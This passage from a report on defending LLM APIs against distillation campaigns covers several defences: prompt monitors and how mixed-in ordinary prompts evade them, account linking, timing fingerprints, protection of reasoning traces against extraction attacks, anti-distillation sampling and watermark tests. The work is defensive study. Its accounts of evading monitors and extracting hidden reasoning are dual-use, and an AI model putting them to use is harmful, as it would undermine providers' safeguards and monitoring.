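These figures overstate how well a provider could do, because the best procedure requires knowing both sets of probabilities. Khilar's practical version learns what is normal from past weeks and adds up evidence in a way that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. Because a short history limits how much evidence one week can provide, even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to detect. Reacting to the first weekly alarm is quicker, but about a quarter of the runs without a campaign raised at least one false alarm over 16 weeks.

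A similar calculation limits how many useful questions a campaign can ask unnoticed. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary prompts were about the kind of maths the simulated stealer wanted. At that rate, about 290 of the 19,680 prompts the campaign sends in 12 weeks would be about such maths. If an ideal monitor had a list of the accounts to watch, the stealer could add only about 51 more at α = 1%. If the monitor had only the type of user each account resembled, about 14 accounts devoted to maths could hide among 100,000 customers for the same period. Both limits are low because few ordinary users ask about maths, so a stealer that wanted a more popular subject, such as programming, could ask more questions unnoticed.

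### Results on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on conversations from April 2023 to April 2024, repeatedly checking new versions against the same 24 weeks. That tends to inflate results, so Khilar froze the design, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

In each trial with a campaign, 50 copying accounts replaced ordinary ones in a population of 101 to 252 accounts. A detection counted only if the monitor fired with the campaign present and did not fire on the same population without it. The table compares three versions of the monitor. The first finds its group without hollowing, the second uses hollowing, and the third uses hollowing and scores up to 20 groups instead of one.

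| | Without hollowing | With hollowing | With hollowing, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half replaced by ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten ordinary accounts running a maths benchmark | 87% | 100% | 97% |

All three versions of the monitor caught the plain maths campaign in most weeks, but only the second caught it when half the prompts were ordinary. Its detection rate ranged from 50% to 57% across three versions of this mixed campaign. The rate rose to 89% with a different sentence encoder and to 96% when the monitor examined all of a week's active accounts together.

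The percentages are less certain than they look because they come from only 17 weeks. A monitor with a true detection rate of 84% would still have about a 5% chance of catching a campaign in every one of 17 independent weeks. The false-alarm rates are based on two or three weeks with any false alarms. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the false-alarm rate they aim for.

Detection also depended heavily on the subject of the campaign. In the development weeks, the version without hollowing caught generated maths questions 93% of the time and generated programming tasks, which are closest to the firm's, 62% of the time. It caught Alpaca's broad mixture of instructions only 1% of the time. An adversary who wants a general assistant may therefore be much harder to notice than one who wants a particular skill.

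Ordinary traffic also changed between the two periods. Khilar measured coordination as the ratio of the strongest pattern among real accounts to the strongest pattern after shuffling prompts between accounts. This ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. The version that scores up to 20 groups caught 36% to 42% of mixed campaigns during development but none later. A provider that tests its monitor only once could easily miss such a change.

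An alarm is not proof of a campaign, because in the last row of the table, ten ordinary accounts running a maths benchmark looked as suspicious as a campaign. Companies have good reasons to send a model hundreds of benchmark questions, such as deciding whether to buy it. Someone therefore has to review the flagged accounts before the provider acts.

The list of flagged accounts is useful for such a review, but incomplete. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts that the version without hollowing flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

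### What a stealer gives up to stay hidden

A campaign that avoids detection may collect less useful answers. To measure the loss, Khilar trained SmolLM2-360M, the small model that began with almost no ability on GSM8K, on the prompts and answers from each campaign. After 3,000 prompts, the easily detected maths campaign raised the model's GSM8K score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that evaded every version of the monitor raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. Another undetected campaign raised it by only 2.2 points.

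Replacing half the prompts with ordinary ones reduced the gain by less: 2.8 points at 3,000 prompts and 3.8 at 10,000, roughly as expected if the model learned nothing from the ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the task of judging whether film reviews were positive. Campaigns that adapted to the MMD test cut its detection of 5% mixtures from 84% to 70% or 78%, but the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. An informed adversary can degrade all of these monitors, either through the queries it sends or by influencing the history they learn from.

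The 42% figure needs the same caution as Khilar's other results for this one small student, which had no live source model to learn from. The test had only 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers. Khilar also used a small language model to write prompts in the style of real users, and a stronger model might imitate them much better.

Mixing in ordinary prompts to hide the stealing made no clear difference for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a student model that already had the skill and mainly had to learn the answer format. How much a stealer loses by hiding therefore depends on what their base model can already do, which the provider usually doesn't know.

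Detection can also come too late to prevent much of the gain. At 1,640 prompts a week, a plain maths campaign caught in its first week had already raised SmolLM2's score by 8.8 points. If the provider waited three weeks for the more reliable alarm, the gain was 12.7 points, compared with 15.9 from the full 10,000 prompts.

### A few accounts among many customers

In the trials behind these detection rates, the copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of the population, but fifty accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. In development tests with shares from 0.4% to 2.5%, Khilar found no version that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. The firm's 500 accounts would exceed 2.5% only if the provider had fewer than 20,000 active accounts.

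When Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 and scored the true set of copying accounts directly, the set still scored above the threshold every time. But the version without hollowing had to find the group first, and its success rate fell from 100% to zero as the copying accounts' share of the population dropped from 20% to 0.5%. As the number of ordinary accounts grew, the strongest pattern more often came from them.

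When it scored up to 20 groups, the monitor found 93% to 100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only with thresholds chosen using the test data, which a provider cannot do. With realistic thresholds, the best false-alarm rate was 5%, and between about a quarter and a half of the flagged accounts were innocent. For a population of 100,000, Khilar estimates that the monitor would flag about 160 ordinary accounts a week. Dividing the customers into smaller groups failed in all 352 tests, because each group may then contain just one copying account.

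Comparing prompts works much better as an addition to other evidence, when the provider has already linked some of a campaign's accounts and wants to find the rest.

A business API could be easier or harder to monitor than WildChat. Its customers send many more automated requests, which may form tighter groups, but the customers may also have steadier habits. The monitor left out WildChat's least active accounts, where a patient stealer might hide. Khilar thinks the most important next step is to take measurements on a real provider's logs.

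Nobody has yet tested the monitor on relays, which forward real customers' requests. If groups of ordinary users who behave like the relay's accounts appear every week, π is 1 and the power of any monitor that uses only queries is no greater than its false-alarm rate. But a real relay might leave a recognisable pattern if it mixes several customers' conversations in one account or forwards only the most valuable requests.

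### Whether observing queries can give a guarantee

Khilar's monitors may improve, but Karchmer (2023) used cryptography to show that no efficient monitor that sees only queries can be mathematically proven to stop the stealing of every kind of model. "Efficient" means that the monitor's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

The argument builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which considers a learner who queries an unknown function while an eavesdropper watches. The learner converts the queries it wants to make into others that look random, and keeps secret the information that lets it recover what it needs from the replies. An efficient eavesdropper sees the queries and replies but learns essentially nothing about what the learner is trying to learn. According to *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), algorithms of this kind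 give model-stealing attacks that no defence can efficiently stop by analysing the distribution of queries alone.

The functions in the 2021 paper are decision trees and parities, which indicate whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Both are far simpler than a language model. A random string of bits is a normal input to a parity function, whereas random characters sent to a chatbot would look strange. The result rules out a general guarantee for monitors, but it does not give the firm a way to hide its programming questions.

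It also depends on the unproved assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) defines the problem as recovering a secret string of *n* bits from noisy samples. Each sample consists of a random *n*-bit string *a* and one bit *b*. Before noise is added, *b* is 0 if the secret and *a* both have a 1 in an even number of positions, and 1 if that number is odd. If the secret is 1011 and *a* is 1101, both have a 1 in two positions, so *b* is 0. Each *b* is then flipped with a fixed probability, say 10%.

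Without the flips, anyone could find the secret with school algebra from slightly more than n samples, but nobody knows an efficient method that works when the flips are present. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the hardness of this problem a foundational assumption in cryptography, which supports systems including public-key encryption.

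In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a different hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed the proof on their blog on 28 October. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any true exponential but is still far from efficient.

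This refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove the LPN assumption, because LPN's hardness was never a consequence of the hypothesis. Cryptographers already knew an algorithm for LPN with a running time of roughly 2^(n/log n), which is also less than exponential. For large n, rewriting an LPN problem as 3-SAT and applying the new algorithm would be slower than using the older one, even if the rewriting added no variables, and it adds many. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* likewise reports that the breakthrough does not directly break existing encryption.

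The ideas behind the new algorithm could still lead to a faster attack on LPN. In an earlier post, Aaronson reported hearing that AI companies were starting to investigate whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic methods. If one of them found an efficient algorithm for LPN, Karchmer's argument would fail. Khilar's bound of α/π would still hold, because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute.

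## How providers link accounts and limit what the API gives away

The bound of α/π applies to a monitor that sees only prompts. A provider usually also knows how each customer pays, what software sends the requests and when they arrive. Any of these may differ between a campaign and an innocent group with the same interests. The provider also decides what the API returns, so it can make the answers less useful for training without knowing who is collecting them.

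### Combining evidence about accounts

Suppose the provider has 100,000 active accounts, 500 of them belong to the firm, and the provider already knows one of the 500. The odds that any other account belongs to the firm are 499 to 99,500, or about 0.005. If that account shares some feature with the known one, the odds change:

new odds = old odds × P(shared, if the account is the firm's) / P(shared, if it is not)

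The table applies this rule with invented percentages.

| Feature shared with the known account | Firm's other accounts that share it | Unrelated accounts that share it | Probability that the account is the firm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 10% | 0.0001% | 99.8% |
| IP address | 20% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Prompt template | 80% | 1% | 29% |
| Address and template | 16% | 0.001% | 98.8% |

A shared payment card is nearly conclusive evidence that accounts are linked, but here it appears on only a tenth of the firm's accounts. Shared templates appear in far more of them but are much weaker evidence, because honest customers copy templates from the same tutorials and software. Matching device and request metadata, such as the operating system or the version of a software library, is also weak evidence if the setup is common, but it can be strong evidence if the setup is rare.

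The last row multiplies the figures for address and template, which is valid only if the two features are independent among unrelated accounts. They often are not. For example, students at one university who paste in the same assignment share both, so the calculation would make the provider almost certain of a link that doesn't exist.

Providers combine several kinds of evidence to link accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists repeated requests, similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests among the signals that reveal a campaign across accounts. This reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to keep these details about everyone to compare them. The comparison can also identify individuals, since the metadata matching that pointed Anthropic to Moonshot's senior staff would work just as well on an ordinary customer.

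If a provider checked identity documents and allowed each person or company only one account, each account in an audit would again correspond to one real party, except where a relay or shell company hid who was using it. Honest customers would wait longer for access and hand over documents that might leak, and some would be shut out because they lack the right papers. A provider can reduce this burden by checking only customers who want the most capable models or unusually high limits.

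According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI responded to the July campaign by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts, tightening its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and widening its monitoring of related networks.

### Evidence from other companies

A campaign may run partly through the provider's own API and partly through cloud companies that resell the model. A card that pays for one account at each of three companies looks ordinary to all of them, and they can find the link only by comparing records. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services, and shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. OpenAI next plans to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products.

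The US agencies' September advisory also recommends that providers exchange intelligence, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The article lists the advisory's other recommendations as comprehensive detection and targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation.

If one company shares a mistaken flag on a customer and others act on it, the customer may lose access to several leading models at once, with no single company responsible for reviewing the decision. Companies can limit the damage by also sharing the evidence behind a flag, though that means sharing more customer data.

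### When requests start and finish

Payment and network details don't link a stealer's accounts when the stealer has kept them separate for each account. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar's November 2026 paper, uses only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. Providers have these times even for business customers whose prompts they have agreed not to keep.

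Most collection scripts run several workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next. Suppose eight workers share 40 API keys, each worker is waiting for an answer 80% of the time, and each request goes out on a randomly chosen key. The number of requests in progress then has a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Any particular key is in use by a given worker 2% of the time, so the variance for one key is 8 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.157, and the 40 keys add up to 6.27. Khilar divides the variance of the total by the sum of the separate variances:

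R = 1.28 / 6.27 ≈ 0.20

For 40 unrelated customers, R is about 1 because their busy periods are independent. R is much lower when eight workers share 40 keys, because at most eight requests can be in progress at once, and when one key goes idle, another soon becomes busy. In a live test, R averaged 1.00 for random groups of 40 simulated customers and was 0.075 for a pool of 40 keys shared by eight workers.

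The pattern depends on how the client assigns keys. If all the workers take keys in order from one shared list, each request starts while the answer on the previous key is still arriving. Khilar could recover the order of the keys on the client's list from these overlaps.

The provider can also link keys by experiment. For each request, it flips a secret coin and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then switches to a different key, its next request starts later when the answer was delayed. Because the provider randomized the delays itself, it can reshuffle the coin flips and count how often chance alone produces an effect as large, which gives an exact p-value. The test linked separate halves of several pools at p = 0.0005, the smallest value it could return. It added 76 milliseconds to the average answer, and Khilar recommends using it only on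 keys already under suspicion.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

Timing works best when the provider has already identified some of the accounts in a campaign. A program then gives every other account three scores, based on whether it is busy when the known accounts are idle, whether it starts a request just after one of them finishes, and whether it is busy at the same time as they are. To choose among the scores, the program hides each known account in turn and checks which score finds it best.

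The result is a ranking, which researchers commonly score by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. For example, two campaign accounts and three unrelated ones make six pairs with one account of each kind. If the campaign account ranks higher in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1.

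In Khilar's main test, the method started with 20% of each pool and ranked the remaining keys among 742. Within 20 minutes, four types of pool reached an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00. Khilar found the same range after inserting pools into recorded traffic from 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. Other types scored 0.64 to 0.81 in the main test. In an earlier run, one type scored 0.5, meaning timing didn't help identify its keys.

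An AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of unrelated keys rank above a campaign key. That is 35 keys when there are about 700 unrelated ones, but it would be 5,000 with 100,000 unrelated customers. A provider would therefore have to combine the ranking with other evidence or examine only the accounts at the very top.

One of the four successful pools belonged to a simulated legitimate company spreading a single batch of work over ten keys. It had the highest AUC, 1.00, and Khilar's program gave it the same classification as a campaign that picks keys at random. Timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not whether they are stealing a model, because a company processing its own invoices can use the same scripts as a stealer.

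The live tests used one small model and mostly simulated customers, so recorded traffic from the AI service Chutes is a useful check. On that traffic, the method left at least 96% of random groups of accounts unflagged and correctly classified 10 of 11 inserted pools. It also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays, one of them only in a later rescan. But it failed to find inserted pools without a starting list. As with prompts, no test can reliably catch a campaign whose timing is statistically the same as that of honest traffic.

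A provider that knows some of a campaign's accounts can also use their prompts to find more. On its own, the content monitor in Khilar's October paper missed most of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of the accounts at the start, a search for accounts whose prompts shifted in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. The conditions were favourable, because Khilar used the test data to set the thresholds and gave the search the number of accounts to find, neither of which a real provider could do.

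### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

Linking accounts tells the provider whom to act against. Other defences reduce what a copier can collect, whoever it is.

Reasoning traces have had the most attention because they are such good training data. A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the provider can't delete it. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The customer can't read the block, and OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

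After the July campaign, OpenAI separated reasoning traces more strictly between users, organisations and model families. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that if a customer edits an earlier message, the API now drops the reasoning that followed it. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic now stops API accounts opened since 31 August from changing certain parts of the earlier context when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and that older Claude models can no longer read traces from recent ones. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace.

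Both companies also use classifiers, separate programs that look for attempts to make the model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. OpenAI checks the text its model sends to outside tools, and can hold back part of an answer while the model is still writing it.

OpenAI tested its protections with automated attacks. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026) reports. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need on average 500 attempts instead of about two to recover reasoning from an earlier request, and 111 instead of four or five for the current request. OpenAI ran these tests itself,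 and they compare different models as well as different safeguards.

Independent researchers extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, but could not repeat their attacks after the companies had acknowledged the report. This confirms that the companies repaired the weaknesses the researchers knew about. The repeat attempts came before the improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn.

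Hiding a model's reasoning hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the hidden tokens and need to read them to see where an automated job is going wrong, ideally before it deletes something. A summary helps, but it may leave out the step where the error began. Customers who edit earlier messages for innocent reasons also have to change their software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that every common method of collecting reasoning also has harmless uses, so a classifier can't rely on the form of a request alone.

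The text that remains after a provider hides the traces can still help train a student model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students trained on summaries gained a worthwhile amount of capability, and it warns against assuming that summaries remove the risk. Javaheri and colleagues' results with reinforcement learning suggest the same.

### Changing the answers themselves

A usage cap is the simplest way to limit how much the API gives away. If each account may receive 100 answers a month, 500 accounts can collect at most 50,000 a month. But a cap that low would also stop a shop from using the API to answer its customers' emails. Providers generally have to set caps by the customer's size and history, so they still need to know who each customer is.

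Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to fill a copier's budget with useless answers without limiting the number of answers. For each field, they prepared 1,500 questions and answers that are true but of no practical help. The medical set includes humoral pathology, the abandoned theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Each answer mentions three other prepared topics.

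The API scores each request for suspicion using its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and the session's length so far. Once the score passes a threshold, the API adds a sentence mentioning one of the prepared topics to its normal answer. A copier that chooses its next questions from the topics in earlier answers may ask about that topic and receive a prepared answer that mentions three more. It may then spend its budget on medical history.

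The test used GPT-4.1 as the source model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy, with budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries in medicine, finance and law. The defence reduced agreement between the two models' answers by 6.2% on average, without reducing the accuracy of answers to honest users.

The effect is modest for a fairly elaborate trap, and it depends on the copier exploring a subject in this way. The firm already has its list of 50,000 programming questions, so it has no reason to follow the planted topics. The test also used benchmark questions in place of real honest users. A medical student who asks the API to explain one disease after another in a long session might well receive the strange remarks about humours.

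Unlike *Let Them Steal*, the earlier method Antidistillation Sampling changes the source model's token probabilities. Before drawing each token, it lowers the scores of tokens that would help a student model learn, while keeping those that are still likely under the source model. The result should be a sound answer whose wording makes poor training data. But *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method slows the model down and can make its reasoning switch to another language halfway through answering an English question. The final answer may still be right, so a test of accuracy alone would miss these problems.

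*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this drawback by changing only the random numbers used for sampling. These draws are normally independent, but the method makes them related when different accounts ask similar questions. Each account's answers still follow the source model's exact probabilities, so a customer with one account notices nothing. A stealer who pools answers from many accounts gets less new information from each because the draws are related.

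For n draws with an average correlation of r between them, the number of independent draws that would give equally precise averages is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the earlier three-token example, 1,000 independent draws reduced the error to 0.01 nats, small enough to reveal a gap of 0.085 between the two models. If the draws have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 of them are as informative as about 10 independent ones, and the error rises to about 0.10, larger than the gap.

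The method weakened distillation in experiments with both images and text. Its effect on the firm is harder to predict. The firm sends each question only once or a few times, so the effect depends on how broadly the API groups different questions as similar. The paper leaves better grouping under realistic traffic to future work. A legitimate company that uses several accounts would probably also get less varied answers.

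Results for one kind of copier may not hold for another. The 6.2% from *Let Them Steal*, for example, describes a copier that makes at most 2,000 queries and uses the answers to guide its questions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that evaluations without an explicit threat model can overestimate how well a defence works.

### What Anthropic's 90–99% measures

Anthropic announced on 12 October that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%, and called this early evidence. The underlying figure covers only reasoning tokens. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that the number "extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before.

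Suppose a copier collects 7,200 tokens of reasoning and an 800-token final answer for each of 50,000 prompts, for a total of 360 million tokens of reasoning and 40 million of answers. If the provider cuts the reasoning by 99%, 3.6 million tokens of it remain. The total collected falls by 89%, but the copier still gets all 50,000 final answers. The cut doesn't affect the firm, which never got any reasoning.

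KultureGeek notes that Anthropic measured extraction on its own platform, so the figure can't show whether copiers moved to other providers. It also wouldn't count transcripts that a relay operator sells, or a campaign that Anthropic has failed to recognise. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences.

A report from China suggests that the change has nevertheless made copying harder. According to unwire.hk, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr cited an unnamed researcher at a large Chinese company, who said that usable data that once took one attempt to get may now take ten. Another person in the AI data business thought the effect on Chinese models might be greater than that of chip restrictions. Ten attempts would match the lower end of Anthropic's range, but the remark is anonymous, covers American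 providers in general, and comes from an article that has since been deleted.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Some bans came within two hours of the start of a campaign; KultureGeek says "sometimes", while *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* quotes Anthropic as saying "often". Bans this fast greatly limit what a busy account can collect. Alibaba's alleged accounts averaged 480 exchanges a day, or 40 in two hours, so collecting 60,000 answers would take 1,500 of them if each were banned after two hours. The firm's accounts send four requests a day, so a classifier would have to recognise one from a single request to ban it that quickly. Just Security reports that in earlier campaigns, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

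### Wrongful bans, privacy and lost revenue

Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but neither The Straits Times nor KultureGeek specifies whether that is a share of requests or of customers. If it is a share of requests, a business that sends 10,000 a day could have up to 10 wrongly blocked every day. If it is a share of customers, up to one in a thousand would be wrongly flagged and the rest would be unaffected.

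When copiers are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that many of the flagged accounts are honest. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, a rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 of the 99,500 honest ones. If the same classifier caught 150 of the firm's 500 accounts, two out of five flagged accounts would be innocent. A wrongful ban does more harm than a blocked request because it can stop a business that has built its product on the API, so a ban needs stronger evidence and a quick way to appeal.

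Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before answering, where it estimates the filter's error rate at below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts expensive for someone trying to copy the model, but an innocent customer may also pay for an answer that never arrives. KultureGeek expects some customers to find this hard to accept. Secretly changing the answers, as the US advisory suggests for suspected distillation, could be worse for innocent customers, because they may never know why their answers are subtly poorer, while a blocked customer can complain.

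The provider loses money too. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the Sonnet 4.5 prices used earlier, each trillion tokens would bring in $3 million if they were all input and $15 million if they were all output. The Tribune describes the lost revenue as significant. A provider that gives up that much revenue presumably believes the copying is real and costly, but this is not evidence that it has identified the right customers.

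The provider doesn't have to ban an account to make use of a link. Suppose it finds 480 of the firm's 500 accounts but also links 480 innocent ones by mistake. Banning the whole list would cut off 480 honest customers. If it uses the list to choose answers for a test of the suspect model, the mistakes do much less harm. Assuming that every account received 120 answers and the firm trained on 100 of those sent to each of its own, the earlier formula gives

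z = 0.2 × 48,000 / √115,200 ≈ 28

compared with 40 if the list contained no innocent accounts. Even if nine out of ten linked accounts were innocent, z would still be about 13. The innocent customers keep their access, but their privacy is still at stake: the provider has to read their stored answers and, if an outside auditor runs the test, may have to hand them over.

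## Testing the suspect model for traces of a watermark

If the source model watermarks everything it writes, the provider can test the coding assistant for traces of the watermark even if it has linked none of the firm's 500 accounts. The firm's training data carries the watermark's secret bias whichever accounts received it.

### How the bias gets into an answer

The best-known watermark for language models is the green-list scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the source model draws each token, the provider's software combines a secret key with the previous k tokens, called the window, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator picks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the green list, and the other tokens are red. The software then adds a constant δ to each green token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

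The same key and window always produce the same green list, and different windows produce unrelated ones. With k = 2, for example, "list" might be green after "sort the" and red after "print the".

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ. If the green tokens at some point would have had a total probability of 0.25, it becomes

0.25e^δ / (0.25e^δ + 0.75)

With δ = 3, the green tokens' share of the probability is 0.87. Readers rarely notice, because most sentences can continue in several good ways, but anyone with the key can count far more green tokens than chance would produce. The effect is much smaller when one token has almost all the probability. If that token is red and the green tokens together have only 0.0025, the same δ raises their share to 0.048.

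Fine-tuning then passes the bias on to the suspect model. It raises the probability of the tokens in the stored answers, most of which are green for their windows, so the model becomes more likely to produce green tokens after those windows. The model doesn't learn the key or any general rule, so it has no bias towards green after a window that never came up in training. The detector therefore needs test text on roughly the same subjects as the stealer's data.

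### Counting green tokens

With closed access, the detector sends the suspect model prompts like those the stealer probably used and examines each token in the replies and its window. Sander and colleagues count only windows that also occur in the source model's watermarked text, since the others are unlikely to carry a trace. With open access, the detector runs new watermarked answers through the suspect model in the reading mode and checks whether its most likely next token at each position is green.

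If the suspect model never trained on watermarked text, the token it picks after each new window does not depend on the key and is green with probability γ. Over N scored tokens, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution with mean Nγ and standard deviation √(Nγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose the detector scores 10,000 tokens with γ = 0.25 and finds 2,700 green ones. It expected 2,500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 43.3. This gives

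z = (2,700 − 2,500) / 43.3 ≈ 4.6

An innocent model would produce at least this many green tokens about twice in a million tests. The excess is only two percentage points, so detecting it takes many tokens. The same 27% among 1,000 tokens gives a z of 1.5, which an innocent model would reach or exceed about 7% of the time. With 225,000 tokens, an excess of only 0.4 percentage points gives a z of 4.6.

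### Why repeats produce false accusations

The binomial calculation treats every scored token as an independent draw. Suppose a coding assistant that wasn't trained on watermarked text writes "return the list" 500 times in its 10,000 tokens, and "list" happens to be green after "return the". The other 9,500 tokens contribute about 2,375 green ones, for a total of 2,875 and a z of 8.7. The detector would wrongly flag the firm's model because of one coincidence that had a 25% chance of happening. It should therefore score each combination of window and next token only once.

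Copying from the prompt causes a similar error. The detector often gives the suspect model watermarked text, and a model that quotes it back will produce green tokens even if it learned nothing from the source model. With closed access, the detector has to skip windows that appeared in the prompt. In the reading mode, it skips windows that appeared earlier in the same text.

Sander and colleagues ran the test on a model they had fine-tuned without any watermarked data. A sound test should give such a model a p-value of 0.5 on average. With both precautions, the averages were 0.42 under closed access and 0.46 under open access. When they removed exact repeats but still counted text copied from the prompt, the closed-access average fell below 10⁻³⁰. An auditor relying on that result would have been almost certain, wrongly, that the model had been trained on watermarked data.

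Even these precautions may not be enough. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, point out that the expected share of green tokens is exactly γ only on average over all possible keys, whereas a provider uses one. If some common phrases happen to be green under that key, ordinary text might be 50.5% green instead of 50%. This shifts z by only 1 over 10,000 tokens, but by 10 over a million. They suggest trying 50 keys on unwatermarked text and keeping the one whose p-values are closest to what such text should produce. A provider would have to do this before it starts marking answers, because it cannot change the key in answers it has already sold.

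Some watermarks are unsuitable for this test. WaterMax, for example, generates several versions of each passage and keeps the one that scores highest. A model with similar language patterns will tend to predict the same high-scoring tokens even if it was never trained on the watermarked text. On about 100,000 tokens, Fernandez and colleagues got a p-value of one in a million for a model that had no exposure to the watermark, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary green-list scheme. A detector can guard against such false positives by also running the test on several models known not to have been trained on watermarked text.

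### How much watermarked text leaves a trace

In the founding study of radioactivity in language models, published in 2024, Sander and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and k = 2. They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on mixtures in which the watermarked share, ρ, ranged from zero to 100%.

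| | Open access | Closed access |
|---|---|---|
| Detector has the training answers | ρ of 1%: p below 10⁻³⁰ | ρ of 1%: p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Detector has none of them | ρ of 5%: p below 10⁻⁵ | ρ of 10%: p below 10⁻⁵ |

The bottom right-hand cell is closest to the case of a firm that hides its accounts and sells its assistant as a service, and the evidence there is the weakest. The p-value is an average over ten runs, and the weakest run had a p-value of about 0.004. All ten runs tested the same fine-tuned model with different text, so we can learn little from them about how much the result would vary from one suspect model to another.

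The suspect model generated about 1.5 million tokens for the test, which would cost about $23 at $15 per million. The firm's source share of 25% is well above the 10% in the table. If the provider had watermarked the answers and the firm were selling a general assistant, the provider would have a good chance of detecting the copying without knowing any of the firm's accounts, though copying is harder to detect in computer code.

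### What strengthens or weakens the trace

Knowing some of the training answers still helps. In the open-access experiment with a ρ of 5%, p was about 10⁻⁶ when the degree of supervision, d, was 0.1%, 10⁻¹⁶ when d was 5%, and below 10⁻³⁰ when d was 10%. The membership test without a watermark needed a d above 2%.

A watermark with a shorter window (a smaller k) is easier to detect in the suspect model. When that model trained only on watermarked text, a closed-access test on 30,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for k = 1, 10⁻¹⁰ for k = 2 and 0.04 for k = 4. Yet the watermark was nearly as easy to find in the original text at k = 4 as at k = 2. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible windows for k = 1, about a billion for k = 2 and 10¹⁸ for k = 4. A given long window rarely occurs often enough in the training data for the model to learn what usually follows it,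 and it is unlikely to appear again in the text being tested. But short windows also make it easier for an outsider who collects many answers to work out which tokens are green, because each window appears more often.

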